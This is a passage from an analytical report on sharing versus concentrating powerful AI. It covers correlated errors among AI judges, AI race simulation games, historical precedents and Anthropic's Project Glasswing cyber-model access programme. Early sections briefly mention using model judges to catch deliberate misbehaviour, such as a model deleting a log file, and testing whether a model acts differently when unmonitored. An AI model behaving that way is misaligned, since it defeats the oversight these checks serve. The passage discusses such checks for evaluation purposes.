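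Choosing a judge from another company does not fully solve this. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of a wider group of models without seeing the correct solutions. After controlling for accuracy, they found that every judge favoured models that made mistakes like its own. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and Meta's Llama model 67 per cent correct. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent.

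So when OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models, their separate ownership is little evidence that their automated judges are independent. Separate ownership may still matter for the people involved, because a rival's staff have less reason to hide a bad result. A developer could choose a judge by planting known faults and seeing which model finds those its own model misses. It could also investigate whenever a single judge flags a problem, rather than let the majority overrule that judge. In the Colombian test, the majority was wrong on about 14 per cent of questions that at least one model had answered correctly.

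These experiments do not show how well models can detect deliberate misbehaviour. A judge that makes the same geometry mistakes as another model might still notice that the other model had deleted a log file. Judges in practice can also run code or look up sources, whereas those in Goel and colleagues' experiment had to rely on what they already knew. When a judge can prove an answer wrong with such checks, it matters much less whether the judge would have made the same mistake.

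### Simulated races

None of this shows whether competing developers would act on a warning once they had one. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe how players behaved in 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise the researchers ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams play governments and technology companies, typically American and Chinese, that are trying to develop AI powerful enough to transform society. Each turn covers about two years. A team chooses two policy actions and how to divide its research effort, and it can keep either choice secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often using dice.

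Most games had 8 to 12 players. Players included staff of AI companies and insurers, students, and think tank researchers. At least 39 of the games involved people working in or training for AI development or governance. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk.

Companies almost always raced when all research was public. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together in only a few games, and usually at least one team then secretly broke the agreement. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, so leads were hard to keep. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

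No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. The case for concentration depends on a leader being willing to pause, so this result counts against it, especially since so many players knew about the risks. But several teams often reached the finish together on the final turn, when none had a comfortable lead and the game was about to end, whereas a real company would have to face the consequences afterwards. In the game, each team rolled dice to determine whether its system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough to cause a bad outcome for everyone.

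The facilitators thought that nationalising the companies, especially alongside an international agreement, gave the best chance of a good ending. That seems to favour concentration, but only a few games took this route, and some of those collapsed when a team cheated. The players also chose whether to merge, and groups that were already cooperating may have merged more readily. If so, the merger was not what made the ending better.

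The game's designers strongly influenced these results. The three facilitators helped create the game, ruled on players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They drew largely on memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they give few exact counts of how often teams raced or cooperated. They had designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, so it is not surprising that governments usually struggled to keep up. After a treaty, the facilitator asked each team in private whether it wanted to cheat, which may have given some players the idea. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their multiple roles created a risk of bias.

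The designers also tried extra teams in early, less structured games. Teams that could neither do advanced AI research nor directly regulate it had few moves and rarely changed the outcome. This result fits the argument that outsiders need real access or authority to act as a check, though it depends on which moves the facilitators allowed.

A more direct test would randomly assign groups of players to a game with a single leading project or one with several projects that have the same model. Facilitators who did not know the experiment's purpose could judge how the games ended. The test would show whether spreading access changes how people play, but not whether they would make the same choices with their own company's money and reputation at stake.

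## Historical cases of sharing and consolidation

In historical cases, unlike in simulated races, people made choices with real weapons, money and reputations at stake. But each choice happened only once, so nobody can observe what the opposite choice would have led to. Historical cases are most useful for exposing problems that arguments and models leave out, such as a forgotten sample or a company that nobody thought to warn.

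### A second nuclear weapons laboratory

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, was the only American laboratory designing nuclear explosives until 1952, when the government founded a second at Livermore, California. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) gives several reasons for founding it. The physicist Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb. Supporters also expected scientists to do better work if they had skilled rivals, and hoped a separate team would notice possibilities the first had missed. The government duplicated technical knowledge but kept the authority to decide which weapons to build.

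Livermore had instructions to pursue deliberately different designs. Its first few failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but it began to succeed in 1955. Livermore and Los Alamos held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. These produced warheads small enough for missiles on submarines, and explosives that were harder to set off by accident. The laboratories also caught some of each other's mistakes. For example, Livermore spent years on an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion until Los Alamos showed that the concept would not work.

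Separation was only part of the reason the laboratories differed. *Warhead politics*, a doctoral thesis on the two-laboratory system, lists pressures that shaped their strategies, including an informal rule against duplicating work, military demand, and support in Congress for competition. The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment had no such pressure to differ.

The laboratories came to depend on each other much more after 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons. Until then, designers could explode a warhead to find out whether it worked. Now they rely on computer simulations, and the National Academies found that the two laboratories used different programs and models of how plutonium behaves. Each laboratory has more confidence in a result that both predict, and when their predictions differ, they look for the reason and often learn something about the physics.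 Since 2008, a team at each laboratory has also assessed the other's weapons, using its own models and reporting directly to the other laboratory's director. This keeps the weapons' designers from softening the criticism, although the director chooses which issues the team examines.

All this checking takes up substantial staff time. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them purely internal. In 1996 and 1997 two teams separately reassessed the entire W76 warhead, but the laboratories later replaced such exercises with smaller reviews that people found less cumbersome. Competition can also damage relationships. In a later contest to design a replacement warhead, the laboratories presented their designs to officials before their experts could criticise each other's work. The National Academies reported that the contest produced innovative designs but also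 "deep resentments".

A rival lab's review can also be wrong. According to Washington Monthly, Livermore scientists reviewed the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, at the end of the Cold War and mistakenly concluded that it was unsafe. Rivals can also help outsiders scrutinise each other's work in a way that formal reviews don't, if they have the expertise to judge it and a motive to talk about it. In the same article, the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson says that when he wants to know what is wrong with a project at Livermore, he asks people at Los Alamos.

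The National Academies drew on discussions with laboratory experts and its committee members' experience, and had no single-laboratory system for comparison. It also counted better weapons as a benefit. *Laid-Back in the Lab, Maybe, but They Spurred the Weapons Race* (2011) quotes a researcher who believes the rivalry was essential to the emergence of intercontinental missiles, which needed lighter and more powerful warheads. Anyone who wanted a slower arms race would consider that a harm. Two frontier developers may likewise find more of each other's faults but also build dangerous systems sooner.

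The comparison with AI companies is weak in other ways. One government paid for both laboratories and decided what to do with their designs, so neither could gain by selling a warhead before the other had checked it. The laboratories' reviewers also had security clearances and access to the details they needed, while an AI company testing a rival's model can rarely inspect its internals or training records. A government that paid two teams to examine the same model with different methods would be a closer match.

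Even an arrangement like that could lose its value over time. The National Academies noted that many staff were moving between the laboratories and that officials were encouraging them to share programs and methods of analysis. Some observers feared that the laboratories would become too similar to check each other properly. AI companies run the same risk, and no rule against duplication keeps their methods apart.

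### Safety devices for rivals' nuclear weapons

Deciding whether to share safety knowledge is harder with an adversary than between laboratories on the same side, such as Los Alamos and Livermore. The United States faced that decision with permissive action links, which are locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the correct code. It began fitting them to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, so that a thief, a rogue officer or an ally could not use the weapons without permission. It had good reason to want Soviet weapons locked as well, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could start a war that neither government wanted.

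American officials openly described the idea of locks for nuclear weapons in the early 1960s, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would copy it. When China asked for help with such locks in the 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because China might learn too much about American warheads from the details. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States gave Pakistan equipment and training for guarding its nuclear weapons, but not the locks. The law restricted what American officials could share, and Pakistani officials suspected that an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

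In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces much of the difference between these decisions to the technology. A government can explain the idea of a simple lock in a speech, and the other side's engineers can build their own. Later locks were more complicated and more closely tied to the rest of the warhead. Helping another country build one would have required long contact between weapons scientists, who would have had to trust each other and might have given away other secrets.

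The United States gave France more detailed help, which shows how hard it can be to keep safety separate from capability. France was an ally, and the Nixon administration believed a more effective French nuclear force would serve American interests. The National Security Archive's *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* describes a secret programme that covered missiles and weapons technology as well as safety. To get round American law, officials used "negative guidance", answering French scientists' questions as in a guessing game. A few such answers can save a weapons designer from pursuing a bad idea, even if no designs are shared.

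Besides the danger of revealing the design, there is a danger that a leader who trusts the locks will be more willing to keep weapons assembled, spread them among many bases and put them on alert. Each weapon is then harder to misuse, but more of them are ready to fire. Modeling Cooperation describes the same risk compensation among AI developers. But refusing to help is also risky, because the other country may put its weapons on alert anyway, without good locks.

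For AI, this history suggests sharing safety knowledge in its most general form first. A developer could explain how to test whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it, without revealing how it trained its own model. A technique that depends on the details of a particular model would be harder to share safely. AI companies may also share Pakistan's suspicion and not trust monitoring software that a rival wrote. They would more easily accept a method that their own engineers can inspect and rebuild.

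An important difference is that a competitor has more to gain from AI safety knowledge than the Soviet Union had from the idea of a lock. A technique that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a better product, whereas a better lock does not make a bomb more powerful. The Soviet Union could also test whether its lock worked, but an AI developer may have no equivalent way to confirm that a technique would prevent a rare and deliberate failure.

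### Two laboratories for smallpox

Governments tried to reduce the number of laboratories holding the smallpox virus. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, but laboratories around the world still had samples. According to Third World Network, the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), had already recommended that year that only laboratories working with the WHO keep the virus. In 1978 smallpox infected two people in Birmingham, England, and killed one of them, a university photographer who worked above a laboratory that handled the virus. Medical Xpress (2014) attributes her infection to the building's ventilation system.

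The Birmingham accident made securing the remaining smallpox samples much more urgent. In 1980 the World Health Assembly urged every country with samples to destroy them or send them to one of four approved centres. By the end of 1983 only two laboratories officially had the virus, one in Atlanta and one in Moscow. Russia moved its collection to a laboratory in Siberia in 1994. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*, the WHO had neither the authority nor the means to check that other countries had complied, so it accepted their assurances.

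In July 2014 someone found six vials of smallpox in a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health, near Washington. They had been there for decades, and Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reports that two still contained live virus. Tom Frieden, who directed the agency in charge of the official American stock, blamed poor inventory control. The institution did not know it had the samples, so this was not a case of a country hiding them from inspectors. Medical Xpress quotes a scientist who used to keep specimens from his travels in the family refrigerator until he could get them to a laboratory.

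The forgotten vials do not show that consolidation failed. According to Medical Xpress, the Birmingham infection was the last known smallpox case, and two secure laboratories offer far fewer opportunities for an accident than dozens of ordinary ones. But the formula for the chance of a leak includes only known holders. Nobody guards or monitors a forgotten vial, and nobody would notice if it disappeared. An accurate list of holders may therefore reduce risk more than better locks at a laboratory that is already secure.

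Governments have disagreed ever since about the two official stocks. According to Grant's *WHO punts on smallpox*, the WHO originally planned to destroy them in 1993. In 1999 the assembly postponed this to the end of 2002, and the United States later sought another five years. Supporters of destruction want to end the risk that the virus will escape or be stolen from a laboratory that officially holds it. In *The remaining smallpox virus stocks are too valuable to be destroyed*, the virologist Joklik argues for keeping it. Scientists also wanted live virus to develop better vaccines, tests and drugs in case smallpox returned from an undeclared source.

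The vials found in 2014 strengthen the case for research, because they proved that undeclared virus existed, but also the case for destruction, because they showed that even a leading institution could lose track of it. The dispute also shows that custodians can gain influence over what happens to the things they hold. Once two powerful states held the last official stocks, the WHO could not destroy them without those states' cooperation. A body that asked two governments to keep a dangerous AI model on everyone's behalf might have the same difficulty if it later wanted the model deleted.

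With only two holders, it is also important that neither loses its collection by accident. *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus (smallpox) collection* reproduces an official report that the American laboratory kept its 360 distinct samples in two separate stores. One store's freezer was broken for four months in 2021. The laboratory had guarded against the failure of a single freezer while confining the risk of theft to one place. An AI developer can do the same with backup copies of model weights.

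Model weights are otherwise much harder to consolidate than smallpox. Someone can copy a file of weights without removing the original, whereas taking the only vial of a virus leaves it missing. No company was earning money from smallpox, and ordinary medicine no longer needed the virus because there was an effective vaccine. Rival laboratories were also unlikely to produce the same virus independently within a year, whereas AI companies often match one another's capabilities in that time. Even for smallpox, consolidating the samples did not consolidate the knowledge, because scientists had published complete genetic sequences of the virus.

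### Early warning of Meltdown and Spectre

In 2017 a few companies spent more than six months preparing for Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that affected most of the computer industry, while nearly everyone else knew nothing about them. The flaws could let a malicious program read sensitive data from a computer's memory. Researchers at Google, several universities and other companies had found them independently, according to SecurityWeek. Google told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm that June.

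Google normally publishes a flaw 90 days after telling the manufacturer, but it extended this deadline twice, and the companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. The delay made sense because publishing sooner would have helped attackers when users could do little to protect themselves, and the repairs required work by chipmakers, operating system developers and cloud companies. But as programmers prepared the repairs, outside experts noticed their work and worked out that processors had a serious flaw. After a press report, Google published the details on 3 January, six days early.

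According to Defense Daily, lawmakers wrote that fewer than ten companies were part of the original disclosure. AppleInsider lists the seven that a House of Representatives committee questioned: Apple, Amazon, AMD, Arm, Google, Intel and Microsoft. These companies make chips, devices or operating systems, or run large cloud services, so they could protect many people. They were also the companies the chipmakers would naturally think of first.

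Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* describes what happened to some of the others. The developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system, could not tell users when a fix would be ready. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, told customers that the secrecy had limited its ability to understand how the flaws might affect them. Many antivirus makers were not ready when Microsoft released its Windows fixes. Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) also mentions State Department computers that crashed after installing updates for the flaws, although this may have had more to do with the updates than with the secrecy.

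DigitalOcean's complaint suggests that giving some companies safety information early can affect competition even if nobody intends it to. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell cloud services, had months to prepare, while DigitalOcean, a smaller competitor, had to explain to its customers why it knew so little. Early access can help a company keep its customers, even when it gets that access only because it serves so many of them.

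The companies also failed to tell the organisations responsible for warning others. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, learned about the flaws when they became public. So did US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team (IT Pro's *Intel didn’t warn US-CERT of Meltdown and Spectre until hacks were public*). Google said it had followed its usual practice of letting the chipmakers decide whether to inform the government. Intel told Congress that it had followed industry standards meant to protect users until a fix existed, according to SC Magazine's *Intel tells committee it followed industry standards with Spectre/Meltdown reveal*. Intel also suggested that it had not expected the flaws to harm critical infrastructure (Wccftech's *Intel in Hot Water for Hiding Meltdown & Spectre Bugs*). The government had no chance to make its own assessment, which might have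 differed from Intel's.

It is hard to say whether the secrecy did more good than harm, because nobody can count any attacks it prevented, while the organisations left out could describe their difficulties in detail. Telling fifty companies in June would have made a leak more likely, but telling CERT/CC and the smaller system developers a few weeks before publication would have added much less risk, because each would have had to keep the secret only briefly. Embargoes can be staggered so that those who need longest to prepare hear first.

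AI developers now face a similar choice over flaws that their models find. A warning about one processor flaw loses most of its value to an attacker once users have installed the repair. But a model can keep finding new flaws, so access to it remains valuable and an embargo on it has no natural end date. The number of flaws also matters, because chipmakers took several months to coordinate one large repair and could not have done the same for thousands of flaws at once.

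### Voting shares in Intelsat

None of the companies outside the Meltdown and Spectre embargo had a vote on when it would end. Intelsat, which was founded by a 1964 agreement and built the first global network of communications satellites, did give its members a share of authority. The American member was Comsat, a private company that the US government had created to pursue a worldwide system. Intelsat had eleven original member countries, according to Comsat's own history (COMSAT, 1978). The United States led in the technology and supplied the rockets, but it needed foreign partners to help pay for the network and build ground stations to receive its signals.

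Members owned the satellites in proportion to their contributions. The agreement (FCDO, 1966) put a committee in charge of designing, building and operating the system. Any member with a quota of at least 1.5 per cent had a representative, and smaller members could combine their quotas to obtain one. This allowed small countries to be represented, but they had little voting power because votes also followed the quotas.

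The United States began with 61 per cent of the votes, enough to win any simple majority alone. The agreement therefore required important decisions to win 12.5 percentage points more of the vote than the largest member held. The United States could block such a decision, but it needed other countries to pass one. This protected the largest investor and gave its partners bargaining power. William MacAskill's proposed AI project borrows this feature.

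The American share fell as more countries joined and needed quotas. A permanent agreement, *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), came into force in February 1973. It limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board and tied each member's investment to its use of the network. As other countries sent more of their calls and broadcasts by satellite, they had to invest more and so gained votes. The American share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s. The United States had agreed in advance to rules that would reduce its control if the network succeeded elsewhere, so its partners did not have to negotiate each reduction.

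Intelsat's members gained a satellite service that few of them could have built alone, along with part ownership and some say in its development. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) concludes that Intelsat brought major benefits to both the United States and its allies, compared with the United States acting alone. That comparison depends on what an American network would have offered. Competition for foreign customers might have made it affordable too, but those customers would have had no vote on how it was run.

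Intelsat was created to share control of a new technology, but its special position later gave it an advantage over newcomers. By 1999, private companies were also running international satellites, and a U.S. Senate report argued that one competitor should no longer have the legal privileges and immunities of an intergovernmental organisation. It called for Intelsat and Comsat to become ordinary commercial companies. An international AI project could do more harm in this way if its members also banned everyone else from building frontier models.

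The United States also had less to lose by sharing authority over satellites than it might over advanced AI. A telephone network becomes more valuable to every member when another country joins, whereas another holder of a dangerous model may add risk. Nobody expected a majority on Intelsat's committee to decide which country would dominate the world. The members' votes also did not cover the American rockets that launched the satellites, so the United States kept control of the resource its partners could least easily replace. Intelsat is good evidence that countries can run a valuable technology together under weighted voting, but much weaker evidence that a leading state would share control of a technology on which it thought its survival depended.

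### Patterns and the choice of cases

Governments and companies shared most readily when the recipient could not use what it received to overtake them. The United States was willing to describe a simple lock to the Soviet Union and give its allies votes over a telephone network, but it refused China help that might have revealed how American warheads worked. For AI, this favours sharing incident warnings, general test methods and access to hosted models before training methods and weights. It also suggests that developers will be least willing to share where sharing would most reduce their own power.

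The arrangements also tended to miss anyone not already on the organisers' lists. The WHO dealt with laboratories that had declared their samples, and the chipmakers warned companies they already worked with. In both cases the omissions came to light only by chance or after the secret became public. Organisers of an AI access programme are unlikely to notice their own omissions, so they could reduce this problem by asking an outside body to look for holders and defenders they have missed.

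These patterns come from just five cases, and a determined advocate could use any of them for either side.

| Case | A reading that favours spreading | A reading that favours concentrating |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos and Livermore | A second expert team caught mistakes that the first had missed | One government controlled both teams, and their rivalry produced more dangerous weapons |
| Nuclear locks | Describing a simple lock to a rival cost little and could prevent a war | Detailed help would have revealed warhead designs |
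| Smallpox | Two governments gained a hold over a decision that affected everyone | There has been no known case since the virus left most laboratories |
| Meltdown and Spectre | Organisations outside the group could not prepare | A small group kept the flaws secret for months while it prepared repairs |
| Intelsat | Members gained votes as the leading country's share fell | The network began with one country in a dominant position |

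The choice of cases can itself bias the result. All five are well known, and the United States or American companies played a leading part in every one. Cases that were successfully kept secret are also easy to overlook. US nuclear help to France stayed secret until the political scientist Richard Ullman disclosed it in 1989, so a list of nuclear cooperation compiled ten years earlier would have omitted it. Cases in which a government considered sharing and quietly decided against it may never appear in any archive.

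A fairer test would define the set of cases before looking at how they turned out. Researchers could, for instance, take every processor flaw that companies kept under embargo in a given decade and record how many organisations knew, whether the secret leaked and how long those left out took to protect their users. They would still learn little about sharing model weights or authority, but a developer planning an early-warning scheme would get better guidance from this study than from the most famous embargo.

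## Selective access to powerful models in 2026

Like the Meltdown embargo, Project Glasswing gave a few organisations a head start. Its value depended on how fast people could fix the flaws the model found and how soon others would have a similar tool.

### Launch and expansion

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch announcement of 7 April, named eleven partners. They were three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the device maker Apple, the network equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview. Google competes with Anthropic, and CX Today reports that Microsoft has launched its own models to compete more directly with Anthropic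 and OpenAI. Both companies could query Mythos Preview and sell access to it through their cloud services, but they did not receive instructions for building a model like it.

Anthropic described three of the flaws the model had already found. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user's account to full control of a computer. The software's maintainers had repaired all three before the announcement. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that concealed the details but would let the company prove later that it had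 known them.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Once those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million in cash to open-source security, with $2.5 million going through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic agreed to report publicly within 90 days. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such work.

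On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries would join the project. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications, which the first group had mostly lacked. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

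That criterion makes sense if the aim is to protect the most people while giving the fewest organisations access to a dangerous model. A repair to a program that thousands of companies use protects all of them once they install it. But a regional hospital that runs its own unusual software gains little from repairs to other programs, and it would never meet a threshold of 100 million people. Anthropic itself thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the programme in June reached one in a thousand of them.

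### From a list of partners to tiers of access

In August Anthropic began offering limited use of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that business customers could have the model scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but could not instruct it to do anything else. Security companies would build it into their own products in the same way. Careless or dishonest customers can do much less harm if they cannot ask the model for an attack, so this arrangement can reach far more people than direct access. It still depends on checking whose code customers submit, because a list of unrepaired flaws in another organisation's software is useful to an attacker.

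On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams weaker safeguards on its less capable models. The combined scheme has three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out their terms:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
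| Red Team | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Test attacks on systems such as power grids and flight controls | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

All three tiers include Mythos models, and existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier. An individual who wants Defense access must show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. A firm that stages test attacks for clients needs proof of its standing, such as a recent credit for discovering a flaw. A small firm without such proof can still qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic keep records of their use, except some organisations that already had an exemption.

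These rules affect several terms in the earlier calculation of leaks. Background checks and company-controlled devices reduce each holder's chance of leaking, and stored records help Anthropic notice misuse. But applicants mostly attest to their own security controls, so the protection depends on their honesty and competence. The risk of leaks also depends on the number of users, which is larger than the number of organisations. Fifty companies with 75 approved users each would have 3,750 people who could lose a password or sell their access, and the Defense tier has no default limit on users.

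### What the partners and Anthropic found

Published accounts of Glasswing often mix two efforts. The partners searched mainly their own software, while Anthropic scanned open-source software.

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. The model also helped one bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Outside testing supported the claim that the model was unusually capable. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that it was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

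The totals were much higher by October. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scanning had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical. The partner figures came from only 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026), and Anthropic expected the true number to be at least five times higher.

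That multiplier may be too high. Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access in June, roughly six times the 33 that answered the survey. For the total to be five times higher, the organisations that did not answer must have found nearly as many flaws on average as those that did. They may have, but organisations with impressive results have more reason to respond.

Punto Informatico also reports more than 9,300 released repairs. That is about 7 per cent of the number of flaws, but it understates the partners' progress because fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many flaws they had repaired (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*).

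The open-source record is more detailed. As of May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, and the model had rated 6,202 of its 23,019 findings as high or critical. Six outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 as real flaws but only 1,094 as high or critical, so the model was much better at finding real flaws than at rating their severity. Anthropic (2026) has since kept a public dashboard. The table compares its figures for 2 November with those for 22 May, which Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) collected. Both columns include findings of every severity.

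| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |

Reviewers had still not looked at about 31,600 possible flaws in November. Maintainers had repaired 12 per cent of the flaws they knew about, up from 6 per cent, but had acknowledged 71 per cent of reports, down from 91 per cent. Reports may have been arriving faster than people could read them, though some of the unanswered ones may have been recent.

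Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has been the programme's most persistent critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 repairs it counted in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings with all 37,966 possible flaws. The comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because nobody had told them about most of those flaws. The ledger also appears to lag behind Anthropic's dashboard, which shows 629 repairs.

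Garrity's argument about the confirmation rate, which rose from 90.8 to 94.2 per cent, is stronger. In the same ledger he found about 1,650 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. Anthropic acknowledges that its "true positives" include flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer does not intend to fix. A reviewer can therefore correctly confirm a flaw even when reporting it makes nobody safer. Anthropic calls the number of repairs a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

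VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. The catalogue omits flaws that partners fixed in their own systems without announcing them, and these make up most of the partners' reported work if the survey is right.

### Why repairs fell behind

A model can find a flaw with some computing power. But in the open-source scan, a person had to reproduce each flaw, check that nobody had already fixed it and report it to the maintainers before they could start repairing it. Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software. Many were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

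High and critical flaws took two weeks to repair on average, according to Anthropic's May update. That average can only include repaired flaws, and maintainers had by then repaired 75 of the 530 high and critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic had yet to report another 827. Most of the reports were less than 90 days old, and Anthropic had probably missed some repairs because it relied partly on its own scans to find unannounced ones.

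Organisations that could repair their own code did much better. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model without restricted access, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic said they were this fast largely because they didn't have to report anything to outside volunteers. A company like Mozilla has both access to a powerful model and the authority to change its software, whereas in the open-source scan Anthropic had the model, and volunteers had the authority to change the software and most of the work.

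Credits only partly help with this. Anthropic's August announcement included a further $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, and SC Media reports up to $15 million in credits for American state, local, tribal and territorial governments. By June, many Glasswing partners were using a model to sort reports and draft repairs. But a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept each repair, and credits don't pay for their time.

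In October Anthropic introduced a free scanner that sends its findings straight to maintainers who request it. Maintainers no longer wait for outside reviewers, but they have to check the findings themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 he had gone through, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and VulnCheck adds that the other nine awaited a verdict. These results can't show how accurate the scanner is in general, because curl is only one program and has been heavily inspected, and false alarms make up a larger share of reports when fewer real flaws remain. But they suggest that a 94 per cent confirmation rate among reviewed findings is a poor guide to the accuracy of reports that skip the review.

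Security fixes can also endanger people who do not install them, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites research in which the median time before attackers exploited a flaw fell from 771 days in 2018 to about four hours by 2024. Even if that figure exaggerates the change, a partner that releases hundreds of fixes at once leaves customers who are slow to install them with a lot of urgent work.

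### Whether other models find the same flaws

Restricting Mythos Preview could delay attackers only if they had no comparable model. In June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. In May it had acknowledged that public models could find large numbers of flaws, though they could not find the most sophisticated ones or exploit flaws as well as Mythos Preview could.

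Resilient Cyber goes further and claims that organisations have increased the rate at which they find flaws tenfold or more, even with open-source models, provided they build good software around the models. It offers no test of this claim. A fair test would give each model the same complete programs and budget and equally good tools, and would count false alarms as well as flaws. Showing a small model the ten faulty lines and asking what is wrong with them leaves out the search, which is the hard part in a program with millions of lines.

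Anthropic's change to its disclosure policy is better evidence that the head start was shrinking. Like Google, the company has normally given software makers 90 days before publishing a flaw. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will wait only 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. The company shortened the deadlines because models now help write fixes and because a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. It will agree to longer deadlines for fixes that are hard to deploy, including those for critical infrastructure.

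If several models find the same flaw, attackers may soon know about it too, and secrecy mainly leaves users uninformed. Rediscovery does not show that criminals have an equivalent of Mythos, however, because the flaw could have been found by other defenders or by Anthropic's own public models. Garrity recorded a jump in duplicates from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, but Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional large batches, so the jump may reflect when the company recorded the duplicates rather than when anyone found them.

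### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI also runs a trusted-access scheme for cyber defenders and a cybersecurity programme called Daybreak. It restricts the cyber functions of its GPT-6 Astra model for ordinary users, and has extended selective access to biology with a model called GPT-Rosalind.

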